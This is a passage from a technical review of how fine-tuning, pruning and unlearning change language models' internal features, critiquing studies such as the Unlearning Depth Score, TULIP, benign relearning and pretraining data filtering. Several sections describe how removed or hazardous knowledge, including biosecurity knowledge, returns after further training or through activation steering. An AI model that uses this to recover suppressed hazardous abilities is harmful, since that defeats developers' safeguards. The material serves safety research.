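Adding the recovered directions also changed the behavior of the original models, from before the narrow fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had learned the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction to its residual stream. Adding the main direction from the models trained on bad advice made the original models give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this ability was already present but normally inactive. The experiment shows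 that the original models' later layers can respond to the direction, but not that their earlier layers ever write it. In the baking example, the earlier layers may never have done so.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looks for traces of narrow fine-tuning without using a dictionary. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, works directly on the difference between the two models' activations. According to Kassem and colleagues, tools such as the logit lens translate this difference into words, and an AI agent uses the words to guess what the fine-tuning was about, then questions the model to refine the guess.

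A grader tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the Delta-Crosscoder's output alone. The Delta-Crosscoder's scores on false facts and harmful advice were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods scored perfectly on the secret word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. The two evaluations followed different procedures, so small differences mean little. Both methods can reveal what a model was recently trained on, but neither measures how much of the earlier model is left.

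### Supervised fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, kept one autoencoder fixed and tracked how its latents changed during training. Google had already trained the starting model, Gemma 3 1B IT, to follow instructions, so these results concern a further round of fine-tuning. Chopra trained a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each, and the last used only 50.

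The table compares each model's final states with the original ones by cosine similarity, first for the residual stream and then for the latents of the largest autoencoder.

| Task | Stream, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Stream, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
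| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stream's meaning changes a lot even though the stream itself stays stable. Part of the gap between the stream's similarity and the latents' similarity may come from the measurement. Suppose the stream is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) after, and the 10 is the same for every text. The cosine similarity is 0.99. An autoencoder subtracts a constant before encoding, and if this removes the 10, the similarity drops to 0. These latents also count as inactive below a threshold, so a tiny change in the stream can switch one on or off. Testing a random change of the same size, like the shuffled ones that Kousar and Zia used, would show how much the latents change when the change in the stream is unrelated to the task.

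To find which features fine-tuning disturbed, Chopra extracted the main directions in which the residual stream had moved and shifted the original states along each one. This switched some latents on or off. For the directions that switched unusually many latents, Chopra took the ten latents that switched most often and had a language model sort their descriptions into categories.

Many of the selected latents had no obvious connection to the task. After training on mathematics, five of the ten selected at layer 7 concerned unrelated topics such as particular people and places. Latents related to computer code made up five of the twenty at layer 22, and four of ten after training on sentence inference. The share of unrelated latents also varied with dictionary size. After training on tool calling, it fell at layer 22 from 42.5 per cent with the smallest dictionary to 12 per cent with the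 largest, which suggests that small dictionaries mix several concepts in one latent. These results make it plausible that fine-tuning disturbs some unrelated features, but there are too few results to estimate how much.

Chopra also reports that refusal training affects earlier layers more than other training does, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The procedure always keeps ten latents per selected direction, so these figures mean only that three directions passed the cut-off at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table don't support the claim. Refusal training changed the latents much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, and at layer 7 it changed them slightly less than training on mathematics or sentence inference did.

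### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The kind of training may also affect how many features stay shared. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematical problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce complete solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

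In the crosscoders, most features were shared between the base and fine-tuned models after either kind of training, but supervised fine-tuning produced many more latents that seemed to belong to only one of the two models. A crosscoder trained on all three models together gave the same result.

However, the loss contained the same kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to produce false labels. Supervised fine-tuning may really have added more features, or it may have weakened or strengthened more of the shared ones. Shrinkage can make those shared features look added or lost. Either explanation would mean supervised fine-tuning changed the stream more, so the comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy than either count of new features.

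Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 most model-specific latents through training. After supervised fine-tuning began, the list stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next, but under reinforcement learning it changed almost completely until near the end. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that such crosscoders may learn different dictionaries.

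They then looked for features behind the improvement on tasks other than mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and kept the latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across five tests. This left 50 latents for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting these latents to zero made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions, and raising them in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent.

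Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the base models already had the relevant knowledge. The choice of questions exaggerates the effect. Before the intervention, the trained models answered every selected question correctly and the base models answered every one incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the trained models' scores and raise the base models' scores. On multiple-choice questions, even random changes would correct some wrong answers. Changing an equal number of random latents by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen latents.

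### What a count of shared features can establish

A high proportion of shared latents shows that most of what the dictionary reconstructs at one layer lies in features common to both models. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the whole representation, and it is consistent with the small losses Laubrock found when moving probes between models.

The percentage of latents classified as chat-only depends on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity rule and the training text, as well as on the models. Minder and colleagues examined a smaller crosscoder that another team had trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models. In it, 265 of 16,384 latents, or 1.6 per cent, were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in their own crosscoder with the original penalty and 0.2 per cent in the BatchTopK version. The smaller crosscoder's training text also lacked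 Gemma's chat markers, where many chat-specific latents are active.

Rare features can be missing from the count. A feature of size 4 that occurs on one token in 10,000 adds 4²/10,000, or 0.0016, to the average squared error if the dictionary leaves it out. A feature of size 0.4 that occurs on every token adds 0.16, a hundred times as much. Training will therefore favour the weak, constant feature, even if the rare one determines how the model responds to a dangerous request.

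An autoencoder's ability to reconstruct a vector also doesn't show that the model uses it. The autoencoder can reconstruct a vector that no later layer uses and leave out a small one that later layers depend on. When Minder and colleagues exchanged everything their crosscoders could reconstruct, the difference from the chat model's output fell by 59 per cent over whole answers. It fell slightly more when they exchanged only what the crosscoders had failed to reconstruct, so a complete list of shared and new latents would still have left out much of what made the chat model behave differently.

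The relative decoder norm also compares only the lengths of the decoder vectors, not their directions. With BatchTopK, only 61 per cent of the latents labelled as shared had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. Some of the others may have equal norms but point in noticeably different directions, and a layer that reads the old direction would then receive a weaker signal.

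A direction can also stay the same while the texts that activate it change. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly identical directions. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts. Similarly, DPO leaves the toxic vectors almost unchanged but alters their neurons' activity. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that activates on new texts. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to measure the same direction in both models on the same texts, then remove it from each model to see which answers depend on it.

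## What survives pruning and unlearning

An ability that a model loses through pruning or unlearning can persist or return in three ways. Other components can compensate within the same forward pass, which is called self-repair. The knowledge can remain in the hidden states, where another network can use it even though the edited model no longer gives the answer. Or the ability can come back only after further training, which may build on something the model kept or teach the ability again.

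### A pruned concept comes back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) ran an early test of recovery after pruning in three small language models. They trained each model for three epochs (passes through the data) to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

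The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
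| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of the ability and regained nearly all of it within two epochs. DistilGPT2 lost much less, and removing random neurons hurt it more than removing the chosen ones. The drop in DistilGPT2's score is therefore poor evidence that the chosen neurons were the most important for the task.

The concept reappeared mainly in earlier layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that ranked in the top half for place names. After retraining it held 9 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20 per cent. In DistilGPT2 the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, while in GPT-2 the neurons became more evenly spread across layers. Some of the neurons had already responded to related words before pruning. One in DistilBERT originally had "Bronze" and "Egyptian"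 among its strongest tokens, and came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over the concept, but they warn that the link is uncertain.

Pruning explains part of the move. Judging from the figures, it removed about three-quarters of the neurons in DistilBERT's last layer, leaving few there to relearn the concept. The measure is also a ranking, so half of the neurons always count as place-name neurons, however weakly the model represents places.

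The recovery doesn't show that a feature survived. The English training set contains 7,140 labelled place names, so the model could have learned to recognize them afresh, using whatever general knowledge of language remained in its neurons. Recovery also took two epochs, which isn't much faster than the three the models originally needed. A decisive control would be a model that had never learned about places but had the same pruning and the same general ability. If the pruned model recovered faster than that one, something specific to places must have survived. This control is hard to build for place names, which occur in almost any text, but easier for facts the experimenter has invented.

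### Matched histories

Zhe Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison with 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact had three possible histories: the model learned the right answer, learned a wrong answer to the same question, or, as a control, saw the same names, answer words and sentence forms but never the link between them. Every copy of the model then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made it forget part of what it had learned. Finally, Zhou retrained the copies on the original facts, one at a time, and measured how much the log-odds of the right answer rose over the first 16 updates.

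Suppose the log-odds start at −0.5 in a copy that once learned the fact and at −0.9 in a control copy, and training raises their averages to 1.0 and 0.4. The gains are 1.5 and 1.3, so earlier learning added 0.2 to the gain. Subtracting the starting level matters because the copies that had learned the facts still had a lead of about 0.4 at the start.

The saving averaged 0.177 and was positive in all three training runs. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage over the control (−0.002), so practice with the question can't explain the result. In a rougher comparison with facts entirely new to the model, earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed by about 18 per cent.

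This is good evidence that a trace of the specific fact survived, but the trace was small and the forgetting was incomplete. When Zhou tried to make the model forget more, the copies became almost equal, but only because training had broken the model, whose perplexity rose to about 1,900. The experiment also can't show where in the network the trace lies.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, came closer to locating one. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad early in life. After a switch from German to French, they joined the model's changing encoder to its old German decoder. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about what the decoder scored on shuffled audio (25.4 per cent). Even so, models with this kind of early exposure relearned their first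 language 14 per cent faster than models without it. They also relearned it faster than models that had started with a different but related language, so general similarity between languages can't account for the whole advantage.

The similarity to a model trained only on the first language persisted in the first 4 of the encoder's 12 layers and almost vanished in the rest. Plantinga and colleagues then replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never heard the first language. They write in their abstract that the advantage in relearning speed disappeared, but in their introduction they claim only that a significant fraction of it did. Either way, the swap links faster relearning to particular layers, which measuring speed alone can't do. They suggest that early layers resist change because every later layer builds on their output.

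### The Unlearning Depth Score

The aim of unlearning is usually a model that no one could distinguish from a model trained without the unwanted data. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test how close a method comes without any retraining. Their experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and they need three models. The full model has learned every fact, the retain model has learned all but the facts to be forgotten, and the unlearned model is the full model after unlearning. The score takes four steps:

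1. The experimenter runs the full model on a question together with its right answer, and records the log-probability of the words that matter, such as an author's name.
2. At one layer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream at the positions that predict those words with the retain model's states. The fall in log-probability is the first-stage damage, D₁. Layers where D₁ exceeds 0.05 count as encoding the fact.
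3. The experimenter repeats the patch with the unlearned model's states, which gives the second-stage damage, D₂.
4. The share erased at that layer is D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score for the fact is the average share over the encoding layers, weighted by D₁.

Suppose D₁ is 2.0 and D₂ is 0.5 at one layer. The share erased is 0.5/2.0, or a quarter, and the full model's later layers can still use most of what the unlearned state carries. If the fact has one other encoding layer, where both values are 1.0, unlearning has erased everything there. The score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 1)/3.0 = 0.5.

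Lee and colleagues checked the score on models trained without some of the facts. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it was 0.153 when 10 per cent of the facts were left out and 0.496 when half were. The score also separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them, with an AUC of 0.971 and a best threshold of 0.77.

The table gives scores for eight unlearning methods, each at the setting that did best on a combination of other tests.

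| Method | What the training does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitates the model's own predictions with the right token's logit lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefers a plausible alternative to the original answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Penalizes the original answer, adjusted for its length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the original answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states towards a random vector | 0.667 |
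| NPO | Penalizes the original answer relative to a reference model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the unwanted facts and lowers it on the rest | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Imitates the answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO scored above 0.77. But UNDIAL did badly on privacy tests, which compare the token probabilities of the unlearned and retain models, so a high score alone doesn't make unlearning successful.

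Depth also varied with the kind of question. One IdkNLL model scored 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions but no more than 0.05 on any other type, such as names and book titles. It had learned to answer "I don't know", but most of the facts were still almost intact in the model.

### How to interpret the score

A low patching score is strong evidence that a fact survived, because the full model's later layers used the unlearned state to produce the answer. The logit lens can miss such facts. For the answer "historical fiction" in one IdkDPO model, a logit-lens version of the score was 0.801, which suggests nearly complete erasure, while the patching score was 0.209. Apparently, unlearning had moved the fact out of the directions that the unembedding reads, but the later layers could still use it.

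High scores are harder to interpret. If unlearning replaced a state with random numbers, the full model would fail and the score would be 1. The score could also be 1 if the fact were still in the state along directions that the full model's layers can't use. RMU pushes states towards a random vector, so part of its score may reflect damage rather than erasure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit of 1 makes excessive damage look the same as perfect unlearning, and they recommend also checking the model's general ability.

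The patch also covers only the positions that predict the answer. At other positions, such as the tokens of an author's name, the full model keeps its own states and knowledge. The score therefore measures how much of a fact reaches the answer positions in the unlearned model. It would miss a fact that is present at the name tokens but never reaches those positions.

Lee and colleagues also trained both the unlearned models and the retain model, for which the facts were new, on the forgotten facts for one epoch. The unlearned models' written answers improved far more than the retain model's. The pruning experiment lacked this comparison. The result agrees with the patching results that most unlearning methods leave some trace of the facts in the model.

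### Forming a fact and reading it out

The Unlearning Depth Score puts states into a model that stores the facts. In the TULIP experiment, Kim and colleagues instead copied states into a model that had never been trained on the facts, which they call the oracle, and this enabled it to give every answer. In causal tracing, the model that receives the restored state already stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so partial information may be enough for its later layers to supply "Seattle". The oracle's layers can't complete an invented author's biography in this way, but they can still contribute general knowledge. If the copied state represented "the capital of Japan", they could turn that into "Tokyo". The oracle's success therefore shows that the rest of the computation needs nothing specific to the forgotten facts, but not that the copied state already contains the answer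 explicitly.

Kim and colleagues divide the computation into formation, which builds the answer in the hidden state, and readout. The boundary is the earliest layer where copying the hidden state gives the right token and also does so at every later layer. If copying works at layer 9, fails at layer 10 and works from layer 14 onwards, the boundary is layer 14. Copying at the last layer should nearly always work, since only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so the informative result is how early the boundary comes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the boundary varied widely between inputs.

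An unlearning method that edits the same layer for every fact will therefore act on some answers before they have formed and on others when the model is already reading them out. TULIP instead picks a layer for each input. The true boundary between these two stages isn't known in practice, so TULIP estimates it with the logit lens, as the first layer from which the answer stays the top token. It then trains the state at that layer to be orthogonal to the answer's unembedding vector, while a second loss term keeps the states for other text close to their old values.

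The success score on TOFU is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's probabilities for right and wrong answers differ from the oracle's, so a high score means the test found no clear difference. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5 per cent of the authors in the dataset, TULIP scored 0.89. The next best method averaged 0.54, with large differences between runs. In a single run, editing before or after the estimated boundary worked less well than editing at it.

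Removing a whole field of knowledge was harder. TULIP lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity from 64.7 to 37.0 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. The model's score on a general exam also fell, from 58.9 to 52.8 per cent.

TULIP's training objective removes the part of a state that the logit lens can read. The "historical fiction" example suggests that this may leave information that later layers can use, and measuring TULIP's Unlearning Depth Score would help settle whether it does. Storing the unlearned weights with only 4 bits each cut the TOFU score from 0.89 to 0.30, possibly because rounding undid part of a small change that unlearning had made to the weights.

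### Why unrelated training can reverse erasure

Unlearned knowledge sometimes returns after training on data that doesn't contain it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network has one layer of neurons followed by an output neuron, with no attention or residual stream, so the results can suggest how unlearned knowledge might return in a transformer but can't confirm it.

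The networks learned logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stands for one concept. Some neurons detect clauses, often more than one each, and others suppress false alarms. The researchers erased one clause by one of three methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the network's loss on the clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy to recognize the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network.
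- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on the other clauses.

They then trained each network on only the other clauses for up to 60 epochs. The table gives the share of networks that started detecting the erased clause again at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Erasure method | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|
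| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Kodama and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the erasure may have changed the weights so little that almost any small disturbance can undo it. This fits their measurements, since the weights still pointed in nearly the same direction after gradient ascent or the task-vector method, with cosine distances of 0.017 or less. Distilled networks had distances of about 1, so their weights bore no resemblance to the originals. The second explanation is that the erased clause shared features with the others, so training on the others restores weights that the erased clause also needs.

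To test whether later training reversed the erasure or the weights merely drifted at random, the researchers compared the weight changes from the erasure with those from the training. After task-vector erasure, 96 to 100 per cent of the later change, on average, lay along the same line as the original change. They conclude that training reversed the erasure.

The figures are weaker evidence for that inference than they appear. The measure ignores the sign of a change, and training will tend to move the weights of a clause's variables together because the variables all play the same role. If erasure changes four weights by −1 each, the measure is 100 per cent whether later training changes them all by 0.2, which partly reverses the erasure, or by −0.2, which extends it. The greater recovery when clauses share variables is better evidence for shared features. Clauses with separate variables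 can share neurons too, which might explain why some of them also recovered. The two explanations are compatible, because reversing a shallow erasure takes only a small change to the weights, and shared features can move them in the right direction.

Similar reversals occur in language models. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, even training on loosely related data partly reversed unlearning, and data that overlapped more with the forgotten material reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure matters more for this reversal than a shared topic. Data that looks unrelated by topic may therefore still activate much of the same computation as the forgotten material.

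### Testing facts that stay out of the retraining

When experimenters retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget, its correct answers may come from the new training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by splitting the facts into two groups. They retrain the unlearned model on the first group and test it on the second, whose facts can't be guessed from the first. Any knowledge of the tested facts must then have been in the weights already.

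For information learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy from before unlearning. A model that originally answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly would return to 44 per cent. By this measure, the tested methods had mostly made the information harder to reach.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the unwanted facts in recent fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, which the model learns in fine-tuning, so the scores for the eight methods and for TULIP may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

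### Removal that lasts

Methods that don't start from the old weights leave less removed knowledge to recover. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first unlearns an ability, such as Korean or multiplication and division, then trains a randomly initialized student to imitate the unlearned model. The student behaves like its teacher but relearns the ability substantially more slowly. Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks provide similar evidence. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that lies unused in the teacher's weights.

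Developers can also keep the knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about a hazardous subject, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One would expect this if those safeguards hide knowledge that filtering keeps a model from learning. The paper still recommends other protections for models whose weights anyone can download, since enough training can teach a subject to a model that never knew it.

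In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered the data and also trained the model, throughout pretraining, not to learn the subject from whatever remained. At every model size they tried, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone and with RMU. This makes relearning speed a less reliable measure of what a model has kept. A filtered model has little of the subject to recover, yet the model also trained not to learn it took even longer, so relearning time must depend partly on how readily a model learns the subject and not only on what it still knows.
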